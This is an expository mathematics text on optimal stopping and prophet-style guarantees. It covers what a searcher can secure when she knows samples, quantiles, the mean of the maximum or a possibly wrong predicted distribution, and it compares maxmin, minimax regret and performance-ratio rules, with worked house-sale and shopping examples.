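| What the searcher knows in advance | Guaranteed share of the expected hindsight maximum |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or a number of samples that is a vanishing fraction of *n* | 36.8% |
| *n*/10 samples | 40.5% |
| *n*/2 samples | 55.2% |
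| One sample per option | 67.1% |
| One quantile | 68.6% |
| Two quantiles | 70.8% |
| Ten quantiles | 74.3% |
| The mean of the hindsight maximum | 74.2% |
| A large fixed number of samples per option | As close to 74.5% as she likes |
| The whole distribution | 74.5% |

### Samples and quantiles

A sample is a value drawn from the same distribution as the options, which the searcher sees beforehand but can't choose, such as an offer a neighbour received for an identical house. With ρ*n* samples for a search of *n* options, the guarantee is (1 + ρ)/e, for ρ up to about 0.58. A handful of samples therefore adds almost nothing to the guarantee in a search of a thousand options.

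Samples help because the searcher can treat them as options she has already rejected, so she can pass over fewer real ones. With one sample for every ten options, she can reject the first 30% instead of 37%, and then take the next one that beats everything she has seen, samples included. This simple rule guarantees 40.3%, almost as much as the 40.5% in the table.

With *n* − 1 samples, a simple rule guarantees more than 63.2%. She accepts the first option if it beats all the samples. Each of the *n* draws is equally likely to be the largest, so she accepts with probability 1/*n*, and the average value of an accepted option is the expected hindsight maximum. If the option doesn't beat all the samples, she adds it to them and discards one of the *n* values at random. She has learned only that the newest value wasn't the largest, which depends on the order of the values and not their sizes,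 so the remaining *n* − 1 are as good as fresh samples. She repeats this with each option until she accepts one, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ. Kehne and Kesselheim credit this guarantee to Correa, Dütting and colleagues. The 67.1% in the table comes from a later and more complicated rule.

A quantile is the value that a given share of options exceeds. A searcher who knows the value that one option in *n* exceeds can use it as a fixed cutoff, which guarantees 63.2%. She can do better by using a fixed cutoff for the first part of the search and then accepting any option better than all earlier ones, because keeping a fixed cutoff throughout often leaves her with nothing.

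### Knowing only the average best value

The most surprising entry in the table is the mean of the hindsight maximum, a single number from which a searcher can't tell how likely any particular value is. Until 2026, the best guarantee for a searcher who knew only this number was 63.2%. Feng and colleagues raised it to 74.19%, within half a percentage point of what she could guarantee if she knew the whole distribution.

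Their simplest rule guarantees 69.06% of the expected hindsight maximum. The searcher accepts the first option worth more than 1 − *t* times that expected maximum, where *t* is the fraction of the search that has passed. An owner who expects the best of 100 offers to average €400,000 would start with a cutoff of €400,000 and lower it by €4,000 after each offer.

To see what this rule earns in a long search, let *q*(*t*) be the average number of options in the whole search that are worth more than 1 − *t*. The searcher doesn't know *q*, but it can only rise as the cutoff falls. Her chance of still searching at time *t* is

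*S*(*t*) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ *q*(*s*) d*s*).

Let *a* be her average stopping time, counting accepting nothing as stopping at time 1. Her payoff is the cutoff when she stops plus the amount by which the accepted option exceeds it. The first part averages 1 − *a*.

The excess has two parts. One comes from value between the current cutoff and 1. While she is still searching at time *t*, this accrues at the rate ∫₀ᵗ *q*(*s*) d*s*. The other comes from value above 1, and this is where knowing the mean helps. The hindsight maximum averages exactly 1, so its average excess over 1 must equal its average shortfall below 1. The chance that it falls below 1 − *t* is e^(−*q*(*t*)), so the average shortfall is ∫₀¹ e^(−*q*(*t*)) d*t*. Options worth more than 1 must supply at least this much excess over the whole search, and she accepts any such option that arrives while she is still searching. Her expected payoff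 is therefore at least

1 − *a* + ∫₀¹ *S*(*t*) (∫₀ᵗ *q*(*s*) d*s*) d*t* + *a* ∫₀¹ e^(−*q*(*t*)) d*t*.

It remains to find the worst possible *q*. Write *x*(*t*) for ∫₀ᵗ *q*(*s*) d*s*, so that *S* = e⁻ˣ. The bound then becomes

1 − *a* + *a*² + ∫₀¹ [(*x* − *a*)e⁻ˣ + *a*e^(−*q*)] d*t*.

For each *x*, Feng and colleagues minimize the ratio of the bracket to *q*. They then replace the bracket with *q* times this minimum, which depends only on *x* and *a*. Since *q* d*t* = d*x*, the integral over time becomes an integral over *x*, and the unknown *q* disappears. The resulting expression depends only on *a* and has a minimum of 0.6906 at *a* ≈ 0.602.

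The rule can lose value by stopping too early. Suppose the owner's ordinary offers are all €200,000, and a tiny chance of an enormous offer adds another €200,000 to the expected best offer. She knows only that the best offer averages €400,000. Halfway through the search, her cutoff reaches €200,000 and she takes an ordinary offer. By then she has had half of her chance at the enormous one, so the rule gets her €300,000 on average, or 75% of the average best offer. If she had known the distribution, she would have turned down ordinary offers until the last one and lost almost nothing.

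A curved cutoff does better than the linear one, guaranteeing 74.19%. It starts at about 0.742 and falls slowly at first, while the searcher still has time to wait, then faster towards the end. Feng and colleagues built the curve from forty straight pieces found by computer search. They also showed that no curve fixed in advance can guarantee more than 74.197%. A searcher who adapts her cutoffs to the values she sees can't reach the full 74.5% either, because for some pairs of distributions with the same expected maximum, any rule that is nearly optimal for one falls short by a fixed amount for the other.

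### Why the scale matters so much

In the earlier example with powers of 1,000, each of ten options had a 1% chance of the top value, and a searcher who didn't know that value couldn't recognise it. She can recognise it if she knows the expected hindsight maximum, which is different for each possible top value. The top value is about ten times the expected maximum, while the next power down is only about 1% of the expected maximum. The linear cutoff stays at or above 10% of the expected maximum for the first nine options, so she refuses everything except the top value until the last option, which she takes whatever it is. She therefore gets the top value nearly every time it appears, and almost all of the expected hindsight maximum, by knowing only that expected maximum.

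But the mean of the maximum is hard to learn from experience when rare values dominate it. In this example, someone who had watched five earlier searches would have a 60% chance of never having seen the top value. If she hadn't seen it, her estimate of the mean would be too low by a factor of at least 95. So the guarantee is most impressive for heavy-tailed distributions, where a searcher is least likely to know the mean.

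### A short list of candidate distributions

Another kind of partial knowledge is a prior over *K* candidate distributions. The searcher can then learn from each option which distribution is likely to be the true one, and AmaniHamedani and colleagues give an example in which this learning is very valuable.

A searcher has three options in one of two possible markets. In the ordinary market, each option is worth 100 with probability 1% and nothing otherwise. In the rich market, each is worth 1,000,000 with probability 1% and 100 otherwise, so finding an option worth nothing proves that the market is ordinary. The chance that the market is rich is 1 in 10,000.

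A searcher should accept 1,000,000 and refuse zero. If she ignores what she has already seen, she only has to decide when to start accepting 100. The table shows how much of her expected payoff comes from each market.

| Rule | From the ordinary market | From the rich market | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 100 from the first option | 2.97 | 1.01 | 3.98 |
| Accepts 100 from the second option | 1.99 | 2.00 | 3.99 |
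| Accepts 100 only as the last option | 1.00 | 2.98 | 3.98 |
| Refuses 100 until she has seen a zero | 1.98 | 2.98 | 4.96 |
| Hindsight maximum | 2.97 | 2.98 | 5.95 |

The fourth rule, which also takes whatever comes last, is the best possible. If the first option is worth 100, the chance that the market is rich rises from 0.01% to about 1%. If the market is rich, the two remaining options give about a 2% chance of a prize. Continuing is therefore worth almost 200, so she should refuse the 100. If the first option is worth zero, she knows that no prize is coming and accepts the next 100 she sees.

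As the 1% in this example shrinks towards zero and the other numbers are adjusted to match, the totals approach 4 for rules that ignore the past and 5 for the rule that learns. AmaniHamedani and colleagues extended the example to show that the gap can be arbitrarily large.

### Coming close to the best Bayesian rule

The best rule for a longer search is hard to compute because it depends on everything the searcher might see. AmaniHamedani and colleagues approximated it by repeatedly improving a simpler rule.

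The searcher first chooses a rule whose expected payoff is at least a fraction α of the expected hindsight maximum, such as the 37% rule. She follows it with probability 1/(1 + ln(1/α)). Otherwise she picks a random number *Q* between α and 1, favouring smaller numbers, and accepts the first option worth at least *Q* times *Z*, her current estimate of the hindsight maximum given the prior and the values seen so far.

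Let ρ be the highest ratio of any option to the current *Z* during the search. No stopping rule can earn more on average than the hindsight maximum multiplied by the larger of ρ and α. The simple rule secures the part of this bound that depends on α. When some option comes close to *Z*, the random cutoff secures enough of the rest. Together, the two halves earn at least 1/(1 + ln(1/α)) of what the best Bayesian rule earns.

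Starting from the 37% rule, where α is 1/e, this gives a guarantee of 50%. The same step produces a tighter upper estimate to use in place of *Z*, and repeating the step with it raises the guarantee to 59%, then 66%, and eventually as close to 100% as she likes. The computing time grows quickly with the accuracy she wants, and the method is more a proof of what is possible than a practical procedure. For a short list, AmaniHamedani and colleagues mention a more standard method that divides her possible beliefs into a fine grid and works backwards from the last option.

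The earlier limit near 1/e still holds. With a long list of candidates, a searcher can do nearly as well as her information allows and still get only slightly more than a third of what a prophet would.

### A prediction that may be wrong

A searcher who relies on a list of candidate distributions assumes that the true one is on it. In 2025, *Optimal Stopping with a Predicted Prior* and independent work by Kehne and Kesselheim studied a searcher who has a single predicted distribution that may be completely wrong. She wants a high guarantee if the prediction is right and a reasonable one if it isn't.

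If the searcher trusts the prediction completely, she can guarantee 74.5% when it is right but has no useful guarantee when it is wrong. For example, if real values are far higher than predicted, she takes the first option. If she ignores the prediction and uses the 37% rule, she gets at least 36.8% either way.

She could also toss a weighted coin to choose between these two rules. To keep a fallback of 30%, she would have to use the 37% rule about 82% of the time. When the prediction is right, her guarantee would then be only 43.8%.

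Both papers improve on this with a search in three phases:

1. Until time τ₁, she rejects everything.
2. From τ₁ to τ₂, she accepts a record if it also beats a cutoff based on the prediction.
3. After τ₂, she accepts any record.

In every phase, the searcher rejects any option that isn't the best so far, which protects her when the prediction is too low. The last phase protects her when the prediction is too high, because she stops using the predicted cutoff while there is still time to find an option she can accept.

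To derive the fallback for any cutoff, however bad, suppose first that the best option in the whole search doesn't beat the cutoff. Then no option does, so she accepts nothing in the middle phase. She therefore rejects everything until τ₂ and takes the next record, so by the secretary formula she gets the best option with probability −τ₂ ln τ₂.

Now suppose the best option does beat the cutoff. If it arrives after τ₁ and she is still searching, she takes it. She is still searching if the best of the earlier options came before τ₁, because she has then had no record to accept since τ₁. Her chance of getting the best option is therefore at least −τ₁ ln τ₁.

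Whatever the prediction, she gets the best option with at least the smaller of these two probabilities. This holds for every possible value of the best option, so her expected payoff is at least that share of the expected hindsight maximum. A sensible choice of τ₁ and τ₂ makes the two probabilities equal. The 37% rule is the special case in which τ₁ and τ₂ are both 1/e and the middle phase disappears.

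For a fallback of 30%, the solutions are τ₁ ≈ 0.168 and τ₂ ≈ 0.613. With 100 options, the searcher rejects the first 17. From the 18th to the 61st, she accepts a record only if it beats the cutoff, and after that she accepts any record. Her fallback is less than seven percentage points below the best possible one, and accepting that reduction lets her use the prediction for 44% of the search.

### How much a correct prediction earns

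Kehne and Kesselheim set the middle cutoff at the value that one option in the whole search should beat on average. They put the guarantee for a correct prediction at

γ + e^(−τ₁) − e^(−τ₂),

where γ is the fallback. For a fallback of 30% this comes to 60.3%.

The formula appears to overstate the guarantee for this cutoff. Suppose that one very rare prize accounts for nearly all of the expected hindsight maximum. If it arrives at time *t* in the middle phase, the searcher is still searching with probability τ₁/*t* + (1 − τ₁/*t*)e⁻ᵗ. In the last phase, the probability is τ₁/*t* + (τ₂ − τ₁)e⁻ᵗ/*t*. Averaged over all arrival times, including the first phase, when she would refuse it, her chance of taking the prize is only 54.7%. She can recover most of the loss by raising the cutoff slightly, so that 0.68 options beat it on average instead of one, which gives a guarantee of just under 60%.

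*Optimal Stopping with a Predicted Prior* uses a cutoff that falls during the middle phase, and also covers the goal of getting the very best option. The table compares the rules for both goals. The last two rows have the same fallback of 30%.

| Rule | Share of the expected hindsight maximum if the prediction is right | Chance of the best option if the prediction is right | Fallback for either goal |
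|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the prediction | 74.5% | 58.0% | 0% |
| Ignore it | 36.8% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| Toss a coin between the two | 43.8% | 40.7% | 30% |
| Three phases | About 60% | 51% | 30% |

The three-phase rule is better than the coin because the same decisions both use the prediction and protect the searcher if it is wrong. An option that is a record and also looks good under the prediction is worth taking whether or not she trusts the prediction. With the coin, she ignores the prediction completely in most searches, even when an early option looks excellent under it.

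The same idea gives a searcher with *K* candidate distributions slightly more than 1/e. She uses the candidate that contributes most to the expected hindsight maximum, at least 1/*K* of the total, as her prediction. AmaniHamedani and colleagues show that when *K* is at least 39, she can gain 1/*K* if this candidate is the true one and lose 2/(e*K*²) if it isn't. On balance she gains at least (1 − 2/e)/*K*². With 40 candidates, that is less than 0.02 percentage points, so the improvement is mainly of theoretical interest.

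### The limits of hedging

No rule can achieve the best possible guarantee both when the prediction is right and when it is wrong. For the expected value, Kehne and Kesselheim proved that a rule can't guarantee both 74.5% when the prediction is right and 36.8% when it is wrong. For the chance of getting the best option, *Optimal Stopping with a Predicted Prior* proved that a rule can't guarantee both 58.0% when the prediction is right and 36.8% when it is wrong.

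Kehne and Kesselheim compare two distributions in which the first high value to arrive early in the search looks the same. Under the first, which is the predicted one, a rule can come close to 74.5% only if it usually accepts this value. Under the second, such values are common, and nearly all the expected hindsight maximum comes from a rare, much larger value. A searcher who accepts the early value under the prediction also accepts it here, and usually misses the larger one. If she instead waits to find out which distribution she faces, she lowers her expected payoff when the prediction is right.

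However, the proof shows only that a rule with the full 36.8% fallback must fall short of 74.5% by at least about 0.0000004 percentage points. The three-phase rules fall short by far more, and nobody knows how much a better rule could reduce that shortfall.

A prediction that is nearly right can be much less useful than a correct one. Kehne and Kesselheim show this for predictions that give every event almost the same probability as the true distribution does. Suppose the prediction is that every option is worthless, but in a search of 10,000 options, about 100 are worth something, and their values come from one of the difficult distributions that limit every rule to about 1/e. The prediction is correct for about 99% of the options but useless for choosing among the rest. In general, an error in the probabilities of order 1/*n* can be enough to reduce the guarantee to almost 1/e, because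 the best of *n* options usually comes from roughly the top 1/*n* of the distribution.

When all values lie between 0 and 1, errors in the predicted distribution do limited damage only if they are very small. Feng and colleagues list a 2019 result by Dütting and Kesselheim in which, with *n* options, an error of at most δ in the distribution reduces the 74.5% guarantee by 5*n*δ divided by the expected hindsight maximum. With 100 options and an expected maximum of 0.9, an error of 0.001 lowers the guarantee by 56 percentage points, to about 19%. The 37% rule guarantees more than that without any prediction.

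The three-phase rules also don't use the evidence that arrives during the search. If the first 17 of 100 options are all far above anything the prediction allowed for, the searcher still applies the predicted cutoff to the 18th. *Optimal Stopping with a Predicted Prior* acknowledges this and suggests a rule that moves towards the 37% rule when the values look unlike the prediction, and towards trusting the prediction when they match it. Such a rule might do better in ordinary cases, but it would still face the problem in the impossibility proof, where the searcher has to decide about the first high value before she has any evidence to distinguish the two distributions.

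## Choosing a rule without a prior: worst payoff, regret or fraction of the optimum

Suppose a searcher has no prediction and can search for as long as she likes, with full recall, a discount factor δ and an outside option worth *x*₀ > 0. The options are i.i.d. draws from a distribution she doesn't know. Without a prior, she has to compare rules by their worst cases.

Let *U*(*p*, *F*) be the expected payoff of rule *p* under the distribution *F*, and let *V*(*F*) be the highest expected payoff that any rule can earn under *F*. Three criteria reduce the comparison to a single number:

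- Maxmin picks the rule whose lowest payoff *U*(*p*, *F*) over all possible distributions is highest.
- Minimax regret picks the rule whose largest shortfall, *V*(*F*) − *U*(*p*, *F*), is smallest.
- The performance ratio picks the rule whose lowest fraction, *U*(*p*, *F*)/*V*(*F*), is highest.

### Two possible markets

A house owner has a standing bid of €100,000 from a dealer, and her discount factor is 0.9. In a dead market, no other buyer ever comes, so she should take the dealer's bid at once. In a live market, a buyer offering €400,000 comes with probability 1/9 in each round. The reservation value of the live market is €200,000, so she should wait for the buyer.

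She will accept €400,000 if offered it, so she only has to decide what to do while no buyer has come. Suppose that each time she faces this decision, starting before the first round, she takes the dealer's bid with probability *q*. In thousands of euros, her expected payoff is 100*q*/(0.1 + 0.9*q*) in the dead market and (40 + 60*q*)/(0.2 + 0.8*q*) in the live one.

| Chance of taking the dealer's bid each round | Dead market | Live market | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Worst fraction |
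|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 20.4% | 71.9 | 143.8 | 71.9 | 56.2 | 71.9% |
| 12.4% | 58.6 | 158.6 | 58.6 | 41.4 | 58.6% |
| 0% | 0 | 200 | 0 | 100 | 0% |

Among these rules, maxmin picks the first, the performance ratio the second and minimax regret the third.

### Worst payoff

The live market doesn't affect the maxmin choice. The owner would take the dealer's bid at once even if the other buyer would offer €40 million in a live market.

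The same thing happens when every distribution is possible, because one of them never yields anything. Under that distribution, a searcher who looks at even one option gets *x*₀ late or not at all. Refusing to search pays *x*₀ under every distribution, so it has the highest worst-case payoff. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk object that maxmin optimizes for the one prior where payoffs are lowest and therefore offers no insight into how to search.

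Maxmin gives more useful advice if the searcher can rule out the bleakest distributions. Suppose she has a best guess *F*, but thinks that each option comes from *F* only with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise from a source she knows nothing about. In the worst case, that source always yields zero. Her cutoff then solves

*c* = δ((1 − ε) E[max(*c*, *X*)] + ε*c*),

where *X* is a draw from *F*. If *F* is uniform on [0, 1] and δ is 0.9, the cutoff is 0.627 when she trusts her guess completely. It falls to 0.594 when ε is 0.2, to 0.519 when ε is 0.5, and to 0.252 when ε is 0.9. A searcher with an outside option of 0.5 would therefore still search if she half trusted her guess.

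In *Search under the Knightian Uncertainty*, Nishimura and Ozaki (2001) used a general model of job search to prove that a worker's reservation wage falls when she is less confident about the wage distribution. If she doubts the distribution and plans for the worst, she expects fewer high offers, so she will accept a lower wage. More spread in a distribution she trusts raises her reservation wage instead.

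When a searcher judges plans by the worst prior in a set, that prior can change as the search goes on, so a plan that was best at the start may no longer look best later. Riedel (2009) studied stopping problems of this kind in *Optimal Stopping With Multiple Priors*. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk note that updating beliefs sensibly in such models often requires artificially restricting the possible priors.

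The secretary problem, to which Chudjakow and Riedel (2013) applied multiple priors, provides an example of a changing worst case. In a long search in random order, records arrive at the rate 1/*t* once the searcher has seen a fraction *t* of the options. Suppose she thinks that the rate could be anything from *a*/*t* to *b*/*t*, and that it could vary within this range during the search. Once she accepts a record, the worst case is that many more follow, so her chance of having the best option is *t*ᵇ. While she waits, the worst case is that few records come, so she plans for the rate *a*/*t*. Working backwards, she should start accepting records at

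*t* = (*a*/*b*)^(1/(*b* − *a*)).

| Possible rate of records, compared with a random order | Share rejected at the start | Guaranteed chance of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the same | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| 0.8 to 1.2 times | 36.3% | 29.6% |
| 1 to 1.5 times | 44.4% | 29.6% |
| 0.5 to 1 times | 25.0% | 25.0% |

A searcher who worries that there may be either too many or too few records has a lower guarantee but follows almost the same rule. One who worries only about too many waits longer before accepting, and one who worries only about too few starts accepting sooner.

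### Regret

Minimax regret takes good distributions into account, because under them a searcher who stops too early misses a lot. Sobolev and Alexei Parakhonyak apply it to shopping in joint work that appeared in 2015 and is included in Sobolev's *Essays on Consumer Search* (2018). A shopper sees one store's price, *p*, for free. She can buy there, or pay *c* to see every other store's price on a comparison website and then buy wherever she likes. She knows only that every price is between *L* and *H*.

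If she buys at once, the worst case is that another store charges *L*, and she has lost *p* − *L* − *c*. If she searches, the worst case is that no other store is cheaper, and she has wasted *c*. Sobolev associates these cases with "greed" and "fear". If she buys with probability *s*, her expected losses in the two cases are *s*(*p* − *L* − *c*) and (1 − *s*)*c*. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, which gives

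*s* = *c*/(*p* − *L*).

She buys at any price up to *L* + *c*. Suppose prices lie between €200 and €300 and the search costs €20. She then buys at €260 with probability one third and at €300 with probability one fifth. Her largest expected loss is €16, at a price of €300. She could lose €20 if she always searched and €80 if she never did.

The rule doesn't depend on the number of stores or, below *H*, on the highest price. It assumes that stores may have different price distributions, so the first price gives no information about the others. If all the distributions had to be the same, the best rule would still be random, but Parakhonyak and Sobolev couldn't find a formula for it.

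This model's loss function compares the shopper with someone who knows the price distributions but not the prices, although Schlag and Zapechelnyuk describe the model as judging rules in hindsight. The difference doesn't affect the result, because in both worst cases the other stores' prices are certain.

These shoppers search more than shoppers who know the distribution, so stores charge less. With two stores, the average price is lower than in a standard model from 1989 in which shoppers know the distribution and never pay to search.

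Bergemann and Schlag (2011) used minimax regret in a setting that Sobolev compares to job search, with no search cost and no recall. A simple problem of this type has two offers between 0 and 1, and the second may be unrelated to the first. If the searcher accepts a first offer of *x* with probability *s*, her expected regret is *s*(1 − *x*) if the second offer is 1 and (1 − *s*)*x* if it is 0. She minimizes her maximum regret by making these equal, which requires *s* = *x*, so she should accept an offer of 0.7 with probability 0.7.

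Regret is measured in money, so the largest stakes dominate it. If the buyer in the live market offered €4 million, an owner minimizing her maximum regret would take the dealer's bid with a probability of only 1% per round. In the dead market, she would then get about €9,000 on average from a bid of €100,000. If she instead maximized the worst-case fraction of the optimum, she would take the bid with probability 12.9% and secure 59.6% of the optimum in either market. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk prefer fractions because they don't depend on the scale of the payoffs, so they can be compared across problems and across points in the same search.

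### The performance ratio

Schlag and Zapechelnyuk define the performance ratio of a rule *p* as

*R*(*p*) = inf *U*(*p*, *F*, *h*)/*V*(*F*, *h*),

where inf means the greatest lower bound over all possible distributions *F* and all histories *h* that *F* can produce. *U* is now the rule's expected payoff from that point on, and *V* is the highest that any rule could earn from there. *V* is the larger of the best option so far and the reservation value of *F*.

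The benchmark *V* is the most a searcher can earn on average if they know the distribution but can't see the future. In the live market, someone who knew when the buyer would come would wait only when it was worthwhile and average about €211,000. Without that foresight, no rule can average more than €200,000. A fraction of *V* leaves out this unavoidable loss and measures only the loss from not knowing the distribution.

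If a rule earns at least 70% of the optimum under every distribution, it also earns at least 70% of what any Bayesian expects from her own best rule, whatever her prior. She has to use one rule for all the distributions she considers possible, so she can't expect more than the average of their optimal payoffs, weighted by her prior.

The definition also requires the guarantee to hold after every history. Suppose the owner plans to wait through three empty rounds and then take the dealer's bid. At the start, this plan is worth 72.9% of the optimum in the dead market and 74.4% in the live one, so its worst fraction is slightly better than the 71.9% in the table. But after three empty rounds the market may still be live, in which case waiting is worth €200,000 and the bid she is about to take is worth €100,000, so her worst fraction falls to 50%. Under the rule that takes the bid with probability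 20.4%, the worst fraction at that point is still 71.9%.

Requiring the guarantee to hold after every history lowers it only slightly in this example, since no plan can guarantee more than 73.7% even at the start. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk justify the requirement with the example of a chief executive who must defend her search to a board. The directors have different priors and watch the search as it unfolds, and the time already spent is no reason for them to accept a poor decision now. If her rule has a performance ratio of 70%, no director can ever complain that she is giving up more than 30% of what was possible.

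When any distribution is possible, past offers have little influence on what she can guarantee. An offer of €237,000 rules out every distribution that never produces that amount, but for each of these there is an almost identical one that produces it very rarely. The worst fraction therefore depends on the best option so far, not on the other options she has seen.

### Why the searcher has to randomize

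After each history, a deterministic rule either stops or continues, without randomizing. If any distribution is possible, no deterministic rule has a higher performance ratio than refusing to search.

Let *x̄* be the highest possible value, and suppose it is worth waiting a round for, meaning δ*x̄* > *x*₀. A searcher who does not search gets *x*₀. She could have had at most δ*x̄*, which one round of search brings if every option is worth *x̄*. Her performance ratio is therefore *x*₀/(δ*x̄*).

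Now take any other deterministic rule and suppose that every option so far has been worthless. There are two cases:

1. The rule never stops. Under the distribution that never yields anything, the searcher gets nothing when she could have had *x*₀, so the performance ratio is zero.
2. The rule stops after some number of worthless options. The next option might still be worth *x̄* almost for certain, under a distribution that yields zero very rarely and *x̄* otherwise. She takes *x*₀ when waiting is worth almost δ*x̄*, so the performance ratio is at most *x*₀/(δ*x̄*).

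Schlag and Zapechelnyuk state the result for any set of distributions that includes one that always yields zero and one that always yields *x̄*. That is slightly too broad. If these were the only two, the searcher could tell which she faced by looking at one option. With a dealer's bid of €100,000 and a highest offer of €400,000, looking once would secure 90% of the optimum, compared with 28% if she refused to search. The proof works if she can also face mixtures of the two, because a worthless option then doesn't rule out a good distribution.

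In the two-market example, an empty round never rules out the live market. Every deterministic rule either waits forever, which makes its worst fraction of the optimum zero, or gives up at some point, when its fraction in the live market is 50%. Taking the bid with probability 20.4% each round raises the worst fraction to 71.9%, because the owner has some chance of either stopping or continuing after every empty round. When any distribution is possible, some randomized rules still guarantee at least a quarter of the optimum.

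Tossing a coin to choose a rule helps only if the searcher averages over the outcomes of the toss before looking for the worst distribution, as Malladi (2025) points out in *Searching in the Dark and Learning Where to Look*. If she instead considers the worst case for each outcome separately, she gains nothing, because each outcome leaves her with a deterministic rule. Malladi's searcher uses deterministic rules and chooses where to look, knowing only that similar items have similar quality. Her plan stays optimal whatever she finds. She keeps revising a list of items to inspect, guarding against the possibility that nothing on the list is better than her best find and that the best item is not on it.

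### Bayesian rules and the worst case

A Bayesian has a reason to toss a coin only if stopping and continuing are worth exactly the same to her, and a slight change in her prior would break the tie. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk conclude that Bayesian rules are deterministic, and therefore not robust, for all priors except those that produce such a tie. In a 2016 draft, they add that without an outside option, the fraction of the optimum that a Bayesian rule guarantees is zero.

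A Bayesian could object that this standard gives the worst case too much weight. In the second case of the proof, the searcher might have seen six worthless options in a row, which has a one-in-a-trillion chance under a distribution that yields zero only 1% of the time. She would dismiss that distribution as an explanation, but it still counts fully toward the performance ratio. In the owner's case, fifty empty rounds are about 360 times as likely in a dead market as in a live one, yet the rule with the best performance ratio still continues with probability 80%.

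Whether this matters depends on how confident the owner can be in her prior. The table shows her expected payoff, in thousands of euros, if her prior is right.

| Prior probability of a live market | Best Bayesian plan | Payoff of that plan | Payoff when taking the bid with probability 20.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Take the bid at once | 100 | 72.6 |
| 10% | Take the bid at once | 100 | 79.1 |
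| 50% | Give up after 6 empty rounds | 113.5 | 107.9 |
| 90% | Give up after 25 empty rounds | 180.4 | 136.7 |

An owner undecided between the two markets gives up only 5% of her expected payoff by using the randomized rule. One who has good reason to be nearly sure gives up about a quarter, which is a lot to lose for protection against something she considers unlikely. But if she is 90% sure of a live market and wrong, she gets only 7% of the dealer's bid under the Bayesian plan.

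So the Bayesian reply is persuasive when the prior rests on evidence, such as sales of similar houses, but weaker when the owner chose her prior for convenience or has to answer to people who don't share it. Even then, she may know enough to exclude some priors. Sobolev describes joint work with Karl Schlag on a searcher who does this when options can have only two values. Under her best rule, she still randomizes but becomes more pessimistic as the search fails. This rule guarantees more than any rule that doesn't depend on the past.

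## A rule that guarantees a fraction of the best possible payoff

Schlag and Zapechelnyuk worked out what fraction of the optimal payoff a searcher can guarantee without knowing the distribution of values. The optimal payoff is the expected payoff of the best rule for the true distribution. If at most one possible value beats her outside option, she can guarantee at least half of it. If any distribution is possible, she can guarantee at least a quarter. In both cases the guaranteed fraction is much higher when her outside option isn't negligible compared with the highest possible value.

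### One value worth waiting for

Suppose a house owner has a standing bid from a dealer, and only a property developer would pay more. She doesn't know how likely a developer is to make an offer in any round, or whether one ever will. She knows that all developers would pay the same price, but not what it is. She should accept the first developer's offer, since no later offer can be higher, so she only has to decide how long to wait for one.

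Let *q* be her probability of taking the dealer's bid in each round before a developer has called. It helps to think of the discount factor δ as a chance of survival. Multiplying her payoff by δ each round has the same effect on her average as a probability of 1 − δ, each round, that the search collapses and leaves her with nothing. The probability that she stops before it collapses, if no developer calls, is

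κ = *q* + δ(1 − *q*)*q* + δ²(1 − *q*)²*q* + … = *q*/(1 − δ + δ*q*).

One of two dangers is that no developer ever calls. In that case, she should have taken the bid at once, and she gets only a fraction κ of it.

The other is that developers are extremely rare but would pay an enormous sum. The dealer's bid is then negligible, and the best rule is to wait until a developer calls. Her chance of finding one is proportional to the number of rounds she searches. If she never stopped, the search would almost certainly end in collapse, but with her rule it collapses with probability only 1 − κ. Each round carries the same risk of collapse, so on average she searches for 1 − κ times as many rounds as she would without stopping, and gets a fraction 1 − κ of the optimum.

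The two fractions add up to 1, so the smaller one is highest when both are one half. This requires

*q* = (1 − δ)/(2 − δ),

and no other chance of a developer calling, or price, gives her less than half. With a discount factor of 0.9, she takes the bid with probability 9.1% each round and waits ten rounds on average if nobody calls. With a discount factor of 0.99, the probability is 1% and the average wait is a hundred rounds. Her guarantee is one half either way, because the optimum is discounted at the same rate as her own payoff.

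She can't improve on this by changing her probability of stopping from round to round. From any round onwards, she either stops before the search collapses or she doesn't, so the two fractions still add up to 1, and one of them is at most a half.

### A limit on how good an option can be

Now suppose she knows that no offer can exceed *x̄*. Her outside option is *x*₀, and *x* is the ratio *x*₀/*x̄*. The dealer's bid is no longer negligible in the second case, so she loses less by taking it too early.

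The worst developers to miss are those who would pay *x̄*. If one calls with probability σ each round, her expected payoff *U* satisfies

*U* = *qx*₀ + (1 − *q*)δ(σ*x̄* + (1 − σ)*U*).

Let *s* be the probability that a developer would call before the search collapsed if she never stopped, so that waiting is worth *sx̄*. Solving for *U* gives

*U* = *x̄* ((1 − *s*)κ*x* + (1 − κ)*s*)/(1 − *s*κ).

If no developer ever calls, she gets a fraction κ of the optimum. To secure the same fraction when she ought to wait, she needs *U* to be at least κ*sx̄*, which rearranges to

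κ²*s*² − (2κ + κ*x* − 1)*s* + κ*x* ≥ 0.

This has to hold for every *s*. If κ is too large, the left side is negative for some *s*. At the largest κ that works, its lowest point is exactly zero, which happens when 2κ + κ*x* − 1 = 2κ√(κ*x*). That simplifies to 2κ = 1 + √(κ*x*), and solving for κ gives the guarantee:

η(*x*) = 1/2 + (*x* + √(*x*(*x* + 8)))/8.

The table uses a discount factor of 0.95 for the last two columns. The guarantee η itself doesn't depend on the discount factor.

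| Outside option as a share of the highest possible value | Guaranteed fraction of the optimum | Guaranteed fraction without randomizing | Chance of stopping each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No upper limit | 50.0% | 0% | 4.8% |
| 1/50 | 55.3% | 2.1% | 5.8% |
| 1/20 | 58.6% | 5.3% | 6.6% |
| 1/10 | 62.5% | 10.5% | 7.7% |
| 1/6 | 66.7% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| 1/4 | 71.1% | 26.3% | 10.9% |
| 1/3 | 75.0% | 35.1% | 13.0% |
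| 1/2 | 82.0% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The formula applies when *x* is at most δ²/(2 − δ), which is 86% for a discount factor of 0.95. Above that, the worst *s* for her can't occur even if a developer calls every round, so she can guarantee more than η.

In the earlier example with two possible markets, the owner had a bid of €100,000, hoped for €400,000, and could guarantee herself 71.9% of the optimum. She knew that in a live market the better buyer would come with probability 1/9 each round. If she knew nothing about that probability, she could still guarantee 71.1%, so knowing it raised her guarantee by less than one percentage point.

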